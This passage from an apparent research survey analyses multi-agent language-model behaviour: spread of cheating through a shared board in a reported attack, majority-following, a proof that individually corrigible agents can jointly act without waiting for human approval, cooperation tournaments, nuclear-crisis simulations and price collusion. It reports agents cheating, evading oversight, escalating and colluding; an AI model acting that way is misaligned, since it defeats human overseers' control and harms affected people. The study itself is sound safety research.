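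When R is below 1, the behaviour dies out. If the chance of adoption is 0.4%, R is 0.8, and a first adopter leads on average to a total of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 adopters, including itself. Small changes in persuasiveness therefore matter much more near R = 1 than elsewhere.

An R above 1 does not guarantee an outbreak. In the case with 200 readers, the first message persuades nobody 13% of the time, and the chain dies out early in about 20% of runs. A single run without an outbreak is therefore weak evidence of safety. Growth slows as more messages reach agents that have already adopted. If the same 200 agents read every message, about 160 adopt if an outbreak takes off.

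A shared message board increases the number of readers without making any agent easier to persuade. If each reader has a 1% chance of adopting a message, R is 0.01 when an agent sends it to one colleague and 2 when the agent posts it on a board that 200 agents read. The message also stays on the board, where agents that start work later can find it. A safety test that shows one message to one agent would record the 1% adoption rate but miss the danger that the message could spread through the board. The operator could reduce R to 0.5 by splitting the board into four, with 50 readers each, as long as no agent copies messages between them.

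The two models treat repeated messages differently. In the epidemic model, an agent's tenth message has the same chance of success as its first. In a threshold model with a threshold of ten, the first nine messages have no effect and the tenth succeeds. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that in the attack on Hugging Face, at least one agent gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue. That seems closer to the threshold model, but a single recorded line of reasoning is not enough to determine which model describes the group.

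### Following the majority

In a mean-field model, each agent reacts to the average of the others instead of to individuals. Physicists developed these models for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, fitted one to language models that had to choose between two options with no reason to prefer either.

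Half the agents started with each option. At every step the researchers picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the others with the option each supported, and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, and the list left out the agent's own current choice. Let m be the share supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second, so that m runs from −1 to 1. For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first option was close to

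P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)].

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through the origin. The number β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. At β = 0 the agent picks either option with equal probability, and at a very high β it always sides with the larger group.

If every agent chooses this way, the average lead after they have all chosen again is P − (1 − P) = tanh(βm). The lead therefore stops changing when

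m = tanh(βm).

An even split, m = 0, always satisfies this equation. Near zero, tanh(βm) is approximately βm, so each round of choices multiplies a small lead by about β. At β = 0.8, a lead of 0.10 shrinks to 0.08 and keeps shrinking towards zero. At β = 1.5, it grows to 0.15, then 0.22, and settles at 0.86, with about 93% of the agents on one side. The group therefore stays split however long it runs if β is below 1, but any chance lead grows into a lasting majority if β is above 1. Nobody can predict from the agents' rule which option will win.

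Unanimity requires a higher β. When everyone else agrees, an agent still dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. That number falls below one when β exceeds half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. The formula fit every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, because that model leaned slightly against small majorities. For most models, β fell as the group grew, so each had a critical size beyond which unanimity was practically unreachable. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still far above the required value in groups of 1,000, the largest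 they tried.

The critical size rose roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The researchers compare the critical size with Dunbar's number, the estimate that people can maintain around 200 personal relationships. The comparison is loose, since maintaining a friendship is unlike reading a list of votes. The exponential trend is also based on a handful of models. The finding that better models agree in larger groups is more solid.

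A later experiment in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) changes how to interpret the critical size. It put the same question to six models, some much newer. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed the majority perfectly at every size tested, so they showed no critical size. GPT-4o's β again fell in larger groups, but only because the model missed narrow majorities in long lists. The decline disappeared when the prompt also stated how many agents supported each option.

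Itkin concludes that the critical size comes from misreading the list and has little to do with the social choice. But in one of the paper's own checks, GPT-4o was asked only which opinion was more common, and it did not get worse as the list grew. De Marzo and colleagues had also found little difference between models on simple counting tasks. GPT-4o can apparently count a long list when asked to, but counts poorly when asked to pick an opinion. The work is a single-author preprint. It defines the critical size as the point where β falls to 1, so its estimate of about 900 for GPT-4o is not comparable with the earlier 80.

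On either explanation, an operator cannot rely on a group's size to prevent it from agreeing. Displaying a vote count removed the limit in GPT-4o, and the newest models reached agreement without one. But both experiments measured agreement on something meaningless. An agent with a goal of its own may resist a majority that it would have followed when choosing between two letters.

Mean-field models work only if the average is a good summary of what agents see. Itkin tests this by replacing each agent in a simulated society with a simple formula fitted to a few hundred or a few thousand of its answers. When all agents react to one common figure, such as the inflation rate, the formula's error falls with the square root of the number of agents, so a group 100 times larger has a tenth of the error. When agents see only their own community, the error stops falling, because the average hides the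 local differences they respond to. These predictions held for 12 of 13 sets of answers from models by five developers.

### Information that only the group carries

A lasting majority shows that agents agree, but not that they do anything together that they could not do separately. Researchers try to detect such joint behaviour with measures of emergence, which test whether the group as a whole carries information that no single member carries.

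The simplest case uses two fair coin tosses, recorded as bits A and B, and a third bit C that is 1 if A and B differ and 0 if they match. Computer scientists call this rule exclusive-or. Knowing only one of A and B doesn't help predict C, because the other is still equally likely to match it or not, but knowing both determines C. Together, A and B therefore carry one bit of information about C that neither carries alone, which information theorists call synergy. If A, B and C were instead three copies of one toss, either A or B would be enough to know C, and the information would be redundant.

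*Partial information decomposition* divides the information two sources give about a target into four parts: the part unique to each source, the part both share (redundancy), and the part available only from the two together (synergy). This is useful for studying groups of near-identical agents because agents that merely act alike produce redundancy. However, a low synergy score does not show that a group is harmless, since a thousand copies doing the same harmful thing may have no synergy.

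Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied the idea to a guessing game. Ten agents each propose a whole number, and the sum has to match a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate and don't know the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond to "too high" by cutting their guesses equally, the total overshoots and the group swings back and forth. To succeed, some agents have to change their guesses while others keep theirs the same.

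The main experiment ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, 200 with each of three prompts. The first prompt gave only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona with a name, an occupation and a personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

One of the tests measures how much information the group's error in one round, V, gives about its error in the next, V′, then subtracts the information that each agent's own guess gives about V′. A positive score means that V predicts V′ better than the separate guesses do. Suppose V is the exclusive-or of two agents' bits and stays the same in the next round. The score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If both agents hold the same bit and V is that bit, the score is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Redundancy therefore lowers the score and can hide real synergy.

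Short runs of data can produce false synergy, so Riedl compared the scores with scores from scrambled data. One scramble mixed up which agent had made which guess. Another shifted each agent's guesses in time, which kept the agent's own pattern but broke its alignment with the others. As further checks, Riedl removed the time trend and compared the groups with a baseline that had no synergy between agents.

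Only about 3.5% of the groups individually passed the usual 5% significance test, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. But the groups' pooled results were extremely unlikely under the scrambled data, and the typical corrected score was above zero with all three prompts. Riedl's test can therefore support a claim about hundreds of groups under one set of conditions, but an operator could not use it to tell whether a particular group is acting as one.

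The prompts changed how the groups behaved, but all three led to similar rates of success. With the third prompt, the guesses of any three agents helped to predict the group's next error, while with the other two they did not. Agents also settled into more distinct roles. Synergy and redundancy together predicted which groups would succeed, but neither did so alone. This fits the common-sense idea that a team needs both a shared aim and different contributions. The pattern was similar in three of four other models, while the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly kept overshooting.

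*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses this experiment to argue that researchers should test claims that a group is more than the sum of its parts. The test improves on observing that a group did well, but the experiment used one simple game that rewards complementary behaviour, and it reduced each guess to "high" or "low" to make the calculation possible. Some of Riedl's other measures cover only pairs of agents, so they would miss synergy that appears only among three or more. Riedl also warns against reading synergy as a sign of sophisticated thought, since very simple systems can have it.

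### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

The claim that security can fail in a group of secure agents rested mainly on experiments, but there is now a proof for one safety property, corrigibility. An agent is corrigible if it cooperates when its developers try to correct it or shut it down, even though most goals give it a reason to resist. Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term in 2015. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible system to an employee crafty enough to block every attempt to fire them.

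*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models an agent that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a human to approve or stop the action. The human knows what the action is worth and the agent doesn't. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1. Acting at once is then worth 0 on average, the same as switching off. If the human never makes mistakes, waiting is worth 0.5 on average, because the human allows the action only when it is good. An agent that is unsure of the action's value therefore has its own reason to defer to the human.

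Humans make mistakes, so a confident enough agent will prefer its own judgement. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) calculate when this happens in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*. In their examples, the human approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and one worth −1 about 27% of the time. If the agent's estimate of the value follows a bell curve, the agent waits for the human's decision as long as the average is no further from zero than half the variance. With a variance of 1, it waits when the average is between −0.5 and 0.5.

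They then put several agents under one human. An agent is individually corrigible if it prefers to wait when all the others are switched off. The group is corrigible if everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium and there is no equilibrium in which some agent would rather act or switch itself off than wait. They consider only equilibria without randomisation.

The main example has two agents that each control an advertising campaign. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, both with a variance of 1. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is worth 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. The table gives the agents' expected payoffs, with agent 1's first.

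| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent is corrigible on its own, but by a small margin. When the other is switched off, it expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting. But if both are on and waiting, agent 1 can raise its payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting, so this is not an equilibrium. Once agent 1 acts, agent 2 does better by acting too. In the only equilibrium, both launch their campaigns without asking.

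To see why, suppose agent 2 will launch regardless. Agent 1's campaign then changes the outcome from the second campaign's value to the mixture of the two. The difference is 0.4 times the first campaign's value minus 0.4 times the second's. Agent 1 expects this to be 0.384, with a variance of 0.32. Half the variance is 0.16, so the expected gain is far outside the range in which agent 1 would wait. If it waited, the human might run only the other campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money.

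If the two campaigns' values added up, agent 1's campaign would add the same value whatever agent 2 did, so agent 1 would face the same decision as when alone. Agrawal and colleagues prove that in this additive case a group of any size is corrigible exactly when every member is, a guarantee they call knife-edge. If running both campaigns brings an extra 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign now expects to add 0.55, just over the limit of 0.5. An agent that expects 0.2 would expect to add 0.35 and stay under the limit. Small departures from additivity therefore threaten the corrigibility only of agents that were already close to the limit.

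The failure also occurs only if the human makes mistakes. A perfect overseer would always choose the best available outcome, so waiting could never be worse than acting, however the campaigns interacted. Better oversight therefore widens the range in which agents wait, both in groups and alone.

Several other assumptions limit how far the result applies to real systems. The agents choose at the same moment, cannot communicate, and share a single overseer. They know each other's estimates, which disagree completely about both campaigns, but do not revise their own. Letting them talk might bring their estimates together, or it might help them agree to bypass the human. The theorem proves only that such failures exist. Agrawal and colleagues report finding them under many other ways of combining payoffs, but this does not show how often language-model agents would fail in the same way, because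 the agents in the proof calculate expected payoffs exactly.

Agrawal and colleagues know of only one previous study of the question, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025), which covers two special cases with two agents each. In an earlier version of their own paper, Agrawal and colleagues illustrated the problem with two national cyber-defence systems. Both systems waiting for approval was one equilibrium, worth 6 to each side, and both acting was another, worth 3. Each system would wait if it expected the other to wait, so the failure to wait came entirely from distrust. Agrawal and colleagues chose these payoffs by hand, and the example falls outside the framework of the proof.

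### Common cause or influence

An analyst applying any of these models can mistake a common cause for influence. Suppose 100 agents receive the same impossible task and start cheating one after another over an hour. The record could fit a threshold model or an epidemic with an R of 2. It could fit equally well if the agents cheated without influencing each other, each starting when it ran out of honest ideas, some sooner than others.

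Anderson distinguishes two ways bad behaviour can appear across many agents. It can spread from one agent to another, or each agent can develop it independently in response to something in a shared environment, such as a code base they all work on.

The most direct way to test whether agents influence one another is to also run each agent alone, with the same model, prompt and task. If 35% cheat alone and 80% cheat when they share a board, the board made a difference. Equal averages do not rule out influence. If half the agents cheat when alone, and agents in groups of 100 copy whoever moves first, everyone may cheat in half the groups and nobody in the other half. The average is still 50%, but if the agents acted independently, the number of cheaters in each group would nearly always be between 35 and 65. Experimenters therefore need to compare the variation between groups as well as the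 average. Because 100 agents that copy one another provide little more evidence than one agent, this comparison requires many groups.

Isolating an agent also gives it less to read. Anderson notes that agents in the Hugging Face attack used exploits that others had posted, so a board can make an agent more able to misbehave without making it more willing. Shuffling partners keeps the amount of reading the same, because each agent receives messages recorded from a different group that worked on the same task. If the agents are only reacting to the task, members of a real group will resemble one another no more than they resemble agents from other groups. An analyst can make a similar comparison from existing logs by comparing pairs from the same group with pairs from different groups. The log comparison misleads if the groups differed in some other way, for example because a server failed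 during one group's run.

Riedl's time-shifted data has a related weakness. Shifting the data breaks all alignment between agents, including alignment that arises because they all receive the same "too high" feedback at the same moment. A higher score on the real data than on the shifted data therefore does not by itself show that the agents adapted to one another, so the additional baselines matter.

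Mixing models from different developers can test whether a pattern comes from shared weights, but the test is weaker than it looks because these models often have the same habits. De Marzo and colleagues found that most models preferred an option called "Yes" to one called "No", regardless of what the other agents supported. A mixed group could therefore become unanimous on "Yes" without its members influencing each other. To avoid this, the researchers named the options k and z and randomly swapped the names at each step, so that a preference for one letter would not consistently favour the same option. The preference for "Yes" over "No" was so strong that random swapping failed to correct for it, and agents sometimes rejected an option that everyone else supported.

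Experimenters can also choose at random which agents see a message, but investigators of a past incident cannot. Outside experiments, agents choose what to read, and that choice may depend on what they were about to do. Anderson thinks the agents that found the hidden message board in the Hugging Face attack were probably already looking for ways to cheat. If so, comparing agents that read the board with agents that didn't would overstate the board's effect, because the two groups already differed. Comparing each agent's behaviour before and after its first visit removes some of this bias, but an agent that was already moving towards cheating might have cheated without the board.

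## Experiments with small games: cooperation, attack and defence, crises

Small games avoid many of the difficulties of studying past incidents. The experimenter sets the payoffs, decides what each agent sees, and can repeat the game as often as the budget allows. For the simplest games, theory also gives an exact prediction to compare with what language models do.

### Attack and defence in five languages

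Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?*, tested two games that security researchers often use. In the first, two agents each pick one of two options, once and without communicating. Agent 1 wins if the picks match and Agent 2 wins if they differ. Whatever one wins, the other loses. A defender guessing which of two systems an attacker will hit faces the same problem. Like the inspection game, this game has only a mixed equilibrium. Each agent picks at random, with equal probability for each option, because an opponent who noticed any other pattern could exploit it. Both agents then average zero.

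The results cover GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B, although the paper's methods section lists GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 in place of the first two. The researchers ran the game in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese. The prompt described each agent as cooperative or selfish, never as an attacker or a defender. The experiment therefore tests the mathematical structure of a security problem, but gives little evidence of how a model behaves when it knows it is attacking something.

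When both agents had "cooperative" personalities, they tended to pick different options, so Agent 1 usually lost. The personalities should have made no difference, because players in a zero-sum game have nothing to gain by cooperating. The results also varied with language. Among the cooperative pairs, GPT-4o was the outlier in English, Llama in French, and Claude in Arabic and Chinese.

Some of this is luck. Proverbio and colleagues ran each setting ten times, and two agents choosing at random would produce a split of 8 to 2 or more uneven about 11% of the time. Across 60 combinations of model, language and personalities, chance alone would produce about six or seven splits that uneven. But in French, GPT-4o's cooperative pairs hardly varied across their ten runs, and random play would almost never be that consistent.

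The second game was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with penalties instead of rewards. Each agent got a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 0 and the other got 10. Some agents knew there would be ten rounds and others did not. If agents know when the game will end, reasoning backwards from the last round leads to constant defection and a total penalty of 60 each, compared with 20 for constant cooperation. Cooperation is also possible under the folk theorem if they don't know.

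The agents mostly defected, and they defected less when they didn't know the number of rounds. Both results fit the theory, but the effect of language doesn't, because translating the prompt leaves every payoff the same. Pairs of cooperative Claude agents had the lowest penalties in English and the highest in the other four languages. Personality also had odd effects. Selfish pairs of Mistral agents got lower penalties than cooperative pairs, while for Llama it was almost the reverse.

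A model that was consistent across languages in one game was not necessarily consistent in the other. GPT-4o was the most consistent of the four models in the prisoner's dilemma but the least consistent in the zero-sum game, so a developer who tested it only on the prisoner's dilemma would have misjudged its consistency in the zero-sum game.

### Replicator dynamics

In these games the same model plays from beginning to end. Over a longer period, owners drop agents that do badly and copy those that do well. Evolutionary game theory describes this process, most simply with the replicator equation. If x is the share of the population that uses a strategy, f is that strategy's average payoff and f̄ is the average payoff of the whole population, then x changes at the rate

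dx/dt = x(f − f̄).

A strategy spreads when its payoff is above average and declines when it is below average, even if no agent understands the game.

The standard example is the hawk-dove game, in which two agents compete for a prize worth 2. Hawks fight for it and doves give way. When two hawks meet, one wins the prize and the other loses 4, so each averages (2 − 4)/2 = −1. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 2 and the dove gets 0. Two doves get 1 each on average.

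If half the population are hawks, a hawk averages 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, and a dove averages 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Neither does better, so the shares stay the same. If the share of hawks rises to 60%, a hawk averages only 0.2 and a dove 0.4. The population average is 0.28, so the hawks' share changes at the rate 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.28) = −0.048 and falls back towards half. At 40% hawks, a hawk averages 0.8 and a dove 0.6, so the hawks' share rises.

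Selection therefore keeps the share of hawks in this population at one half, which equals the prize divided by the loss from a fight. At that share, everyone averages 0.5, while a population of only doves would average 1.

### Which strategies survived

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments with a similar rule. The payoffs matched those in the earlier example of two agents sharing a server. Most tournaments began with 24 agents, two for each of twelve strategies. Ten strategies were hand-written programs, and the other two were a Google model and an OpenAI model that chose move by move. Each tournament had five phases. In each phase, every agent played every other, and strategies that scored above average gained copies for the next phase. The rule squared the ratio of a strategy's score to the average, so a strategy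 that scored 10% above average grew by 21%.

After every round, a match ended with a fixed probability that the models were told. With these payoffs, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the chance of another round is at least 50%. That chance was 90%, 75% and 25% in the three tournaments below, which used the more advanced pair of models.

| Chance that a match ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash: moves that were cooperative | Gemini: final copies | GPT-4o mini: moves that were cooperative | GPT-4o mini: final copies |
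|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 85% | 2 | 88% | 3 |
| **25%** | 77% | 2 | 87% | 2 |
| **75%** | 2% | 16 | 96% | 0 |

In the longest matches, the most successful player was a program that guessed which of four simple strategies its opponent was using and chose the best reply. It grew from two copies to seven. The two programs that ignored their opponents, one playing at random and one alternating, died out. In the shortest matches, the only survivors were Gemini and a program that defects first and then copies its opponent's last move.

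Gemini changed its behaviour as theory predicts, but GPT-4o mini cooperated even more when cooperation could no longer benefit it. In one match it mentioned the 75% chance that the game would end, then cooperated anyway with the stated aim of building trust.

When the chance of ending was 25%, no strategy gained or lost a copy in five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this a sweet spot for stability, but rounding may explain much of the stability. A strategy with two copies had to score about 12% above the average to gain a third, or 13% below it to lose one. The researchers also ran each tournament only once.

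The final tournament started with four copies each of Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, the guessing program and the random program. All three models cooperated on more than 92% of moves and differed mainly in how they reacted to defection. When a model had cooperated and its opponent had defected, Claude cooperated again 63% of the time and Gemini 9%. Gemini ended with six copies, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three.

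Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked models for complete strategies instead of single moves. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in plain language, 25 of each for every style of prompt, and ChatGPT-4o turned them into code. An agent's owner could inspect such code before letting the agent use it. The researchers then simulated groups of 12 players, each with one of the three attitudes. After every player had played every other for 1,000 rounds, the simulation copied one player, favouring high scorers, and removed another at random. It repeated this until only one attitude remained.

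If attitude made no difference, each attitude would take over in a share of runs equal to its starting share of players. Aggression took over in only 4% to 19% of runs when a third of the players began as aggressive, and in 35% to 66% when two thirds did, depending on the model and prompt.

The top of that second range came from ChatGPT-4o with a plain prompt, and the average payoffs explain it. Its aggressive strategies got 1.81 per round against each other and 2.09 against cooperative ones. Its cooperative strategies got 1.55 against aggressive ones and 3.00 against each other. Each type therefore does better than the other when it makes up most of the population. In a large population of just these two types, they do equally well when about 78% are aggressive. Selection pushes the population away from this balance, whereas in the hawk-dove game it pulls the population back.

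The balance point is lower in a group of 12. Nobody plays against themselves, so each cooperator meets one more aggressor than an aggressor does. With eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral players, all three attitudes average about 1.94, so none has an initial advantage. Aggression took over in 66% of runs, almost exactly its starting share.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the experiment with newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. He ran each setting 500 times instead of 100. Both studies also included a version in which 10% of moves were flipped by accident. The table shows how often aggression took over, from the combination of model and prompt with the lowest rate to the one with the highest.

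| Starting group | Share expected by chance | Willis and colleagues | Zúñiga Bolívar |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One third aggressive, no accidents** | 33% | 4–19% | 2–27% |
| **One third aggressive, with accidents** | 33% | 15–37% | 14–40% |
| **Two thirds aggressive, no accidents** | 67% | 35–66% | 12–65% |
| **Two thirds aggressive, with accidents** | 67% | 41–63% | 52–77% |

The main result held up. From an even start without accidents, cooperation was the most common outcome in ten of the twelve combinations, and neutral strategies were slightly ahead in the other two. The 77% in Zúñiga Bolívar's abstract comes from the least favourable setting, where 67% would be expected by chance, so it is less alarming than it sounds on its own.

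Accidents helped aggressive strategies in both studies when the group started evenly balanced. Willis and colleagues suggest that accidents disguise aggression, because a player cannot be sure that an opponent defected on purpose. Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its own strategy also tended to help aggressive strategies. When two thirds of the players started as aggressive, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies took over in 59% of runs with this step, compared with 12% without it. The rewritten strategies cooperated more often and so lost less to retaliation.

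Running the simulation more times reduces the effect of chance on selection, but not on which 25 strategies a model wrote. In Zúñiga Bolívar's version, each model also wrote the code for its own strategies, so some differences between models may come from programming skill. Both studies assigned the models an attitude, so they mainly show whether aggression would be advantageous. The neutral prompt is the closest test of a model's default behaviour, and in most cases the strategies written under it behaved almost exactly like the cooperative ones.

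### Copies of Claude that defected together

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which Claude agents that could talk to one another all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which greatly reduced their rewards. Anthropic reports this in a single sentence, without the payoffs, the number of agents or the number of rounds, so readers cannot tell whether defecting was an equilibrium or a mistake.

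Similarity only makes the agents' choices match, and they can match on defection as easily as on cooperation. Superrational copies would cooperate because they are alike, but that requires them to know that they are copies and to treat their own choices as evidence about the others'. Being able to talk does not change this by itself, since nothing in the game enforces a promise.

Matching also removes the gain from defecting. Suppose two copies play ten rounds, and each plans to cooperate for nine and defect in the last. Each expects 9 × 3 + 5 = 32. Because both have the same plan, each gets 28, which is less than the 30 they would get by cooperating throughout. If both instead defect from the sixth round onwards, each gets 20.

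Agents that share a model and a situation may defect at the same moment without having agreed to. Anthropic describes agents as "low variance", meaning they often act alike where people would act differently. To find out what the agents' conversation contributed, an experimenter would have to rerun the game without it.

Copies do not always defect. In the tournaments that Willis and colleagues ran, cooperative strategies written by one model cooperated with each other in nearly every round, and Anthropic's agents colluded readily in pricing games. Whether copies cooperate seems to depend more on the tendencies they share than on their being copies.

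### Simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also had language models play the leaders of countries in conflict. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several models of the time tended to escalate in simplified scenarios. In another early study, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

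*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Payne gave each option a score, up to 1,000 for full nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions of the options. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had chosen it knew this was an accident.

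The table shows how often each model reached at least a given level.

| Model | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of a strategic nuclear attack | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages are based on 14 appearances per model, counting both sides when a model played itself, so one appearance changes a percentage by about seven points. Both of GPT-5.2's strategic wars were accidents, although it had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Only Gemini chose strategic war deliberately, and only once. Payne also reports that both sides reached the nuclear level in 95% of games, but that figure includes alerts and posturing in which nobody used a weapon.

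Threats rarely made the other side back down. After one side took an action at the nuclear level, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession in any game, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2's behaviour depended on whether the game had a deadline. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its appearances and lost every game against the other models. When there was a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of those games. In one match it showed restraint for 18 turns, then ordered an expanded nuclear campaign on the 19th, just after Gemini had predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay with conventional forces.

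A deadline acts like a known last round in a repeated game, because a reputation for restraint has no use afterwards. Payne concludes that safety tests should vary the time frame as well as the scenario and the opponent. But each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the change in behaviour.

The design also encouraged escalation. Some scenarios included a warning that a leader who backed down would lose its allies, and others included a statement that the opportunity might not come again. Nobody has worked out the equilibria of this game, so a nuclear strike may be a best response given how the game defines winning. Payne calls the rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but people playing the same game would be a fairer comparison than real leaders, who know that real people will die.

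### Familiar games, changed wording and larger groups

Language models' training data includes a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma, and the prompt that Proverbio and colleagues used tells the traditional story of two suspects in separate cells. Willis and colleagues tried to disguise the game, for example as a negotiation over trade rules, and used no terms from game theory, but the models still wrote strategies that resembled textbook ones. Good play in a famous game is therefore little evidence that an agent will recognise the same dilemma when it shares a server with an unfamiliar agent.

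Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorisation cannot explain their results, because the random length of the matches and the presence of other language models created situations that no text describes. Their argument is only partly convincing, because it is a standard lesson that cooperation depends on the chance of meeting again, and Gemini's switch to defection fits that lesson. But GPT-4o mini was presumably trained on much the same material and did not switch, so training on the textbook answer is evidently not enough to make a model act on it.

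The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the payoffs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a story about academics hiding their findings from colleagues, but this problem disappeared when Willis and colleagues moved the story to commercial engineering. Newer models are sensitive to wording too. From an even start without accidents, Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive strategies took over in 2% of Zúñiga Bolívar's runs when the prompt described the game directly, and in 24% when it used a disguised scenario. Each result therefore applies to a particular model and prompt, and rephrasing the prompt can change how models rank.

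Small games are also a poor guide to large groups. Even the tournaments with 12 or 24 players consisted of two-player matches, in which a player can retaliate against the one opponent that betrayed it. In a larger group, refusing to cooperate punishes everybody. Each player also gets less back from its own cooperation. Suppose that a contribution of 1 doubles in value and the group divides it equally. In a pair, the contributor gets its 1 back. In a group of 100, it gets back only 0.02, even though the group still gains 1.

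Willis and Leibo (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested three recent models in group games of this kind with up to hundreds of agents. When agents imitated whichever strategies earned more, the larger groups ended up mostly selfish and poor. This appears to conflict with the cooperation that Zúñiga Bolívar found among 12 players. Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that population size or selection method may explain the difference. The games also differ, and only an experiment that changes one of these factors at a time could show which matters.

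## Experiments with prices and shared resources

When cooperation weakens as a group grows, agents that share a resource are worse off, but the customers of competing sellers benefit. In both cases, each agent serves its own principal and ignores the harm its choices do to others.

### When sellers can keep prices high

In the simplest model of price competition, named after the economist Joseph Bertrand, several sellers offer the same product at the same unit cost, and each names a price. All customers buy from the cheapest seller, and sellers who tie for the lowest price share the customers equally. Suppose the unit cost is 10 and everybody charges 15. A seller who drops to 14.99 earns 0.01 less per unit but gets every customer. Sellers have the same incentive to undercut each other at any price above 10, so the equilibrium price in a single round is 10, even with only two sellers.

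If the sellers meet repeatedly, the folk theorem allows higher prices. Let π be the total profit per round at the high price and n the number of sellers, so each gets π/n. Suppose that after any price cut, everyone charges cost forever. A seller who keeps the price high expects (π/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = π/(n(1 − δ)), where δ is again the discount factor. A seller who undercuts gets almost all of π once and nothing afterwards. Keeping the price high is at least as good when

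π/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ π, that is, when δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The minimum δ is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.875 for eight. If δ is the chance of another round, the average number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so the condition is met when this average is at least the number of sellers. Shops that change their prices every day meet it easily. The theory doesn't explain how sellers who cannot talk would find a high price in the first place.

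### Two sellers on GPT-4

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports the first such experiment with language models. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Their products were similar but not identical, so the cheaper seller gained many but not all customers. With a unit cost of 1, the equilibrium price for a single round was 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would have charged 1.92. Each agent saw the last 100 rounds of prices along with its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. The researchers told each agent to seek the highest long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was a program.

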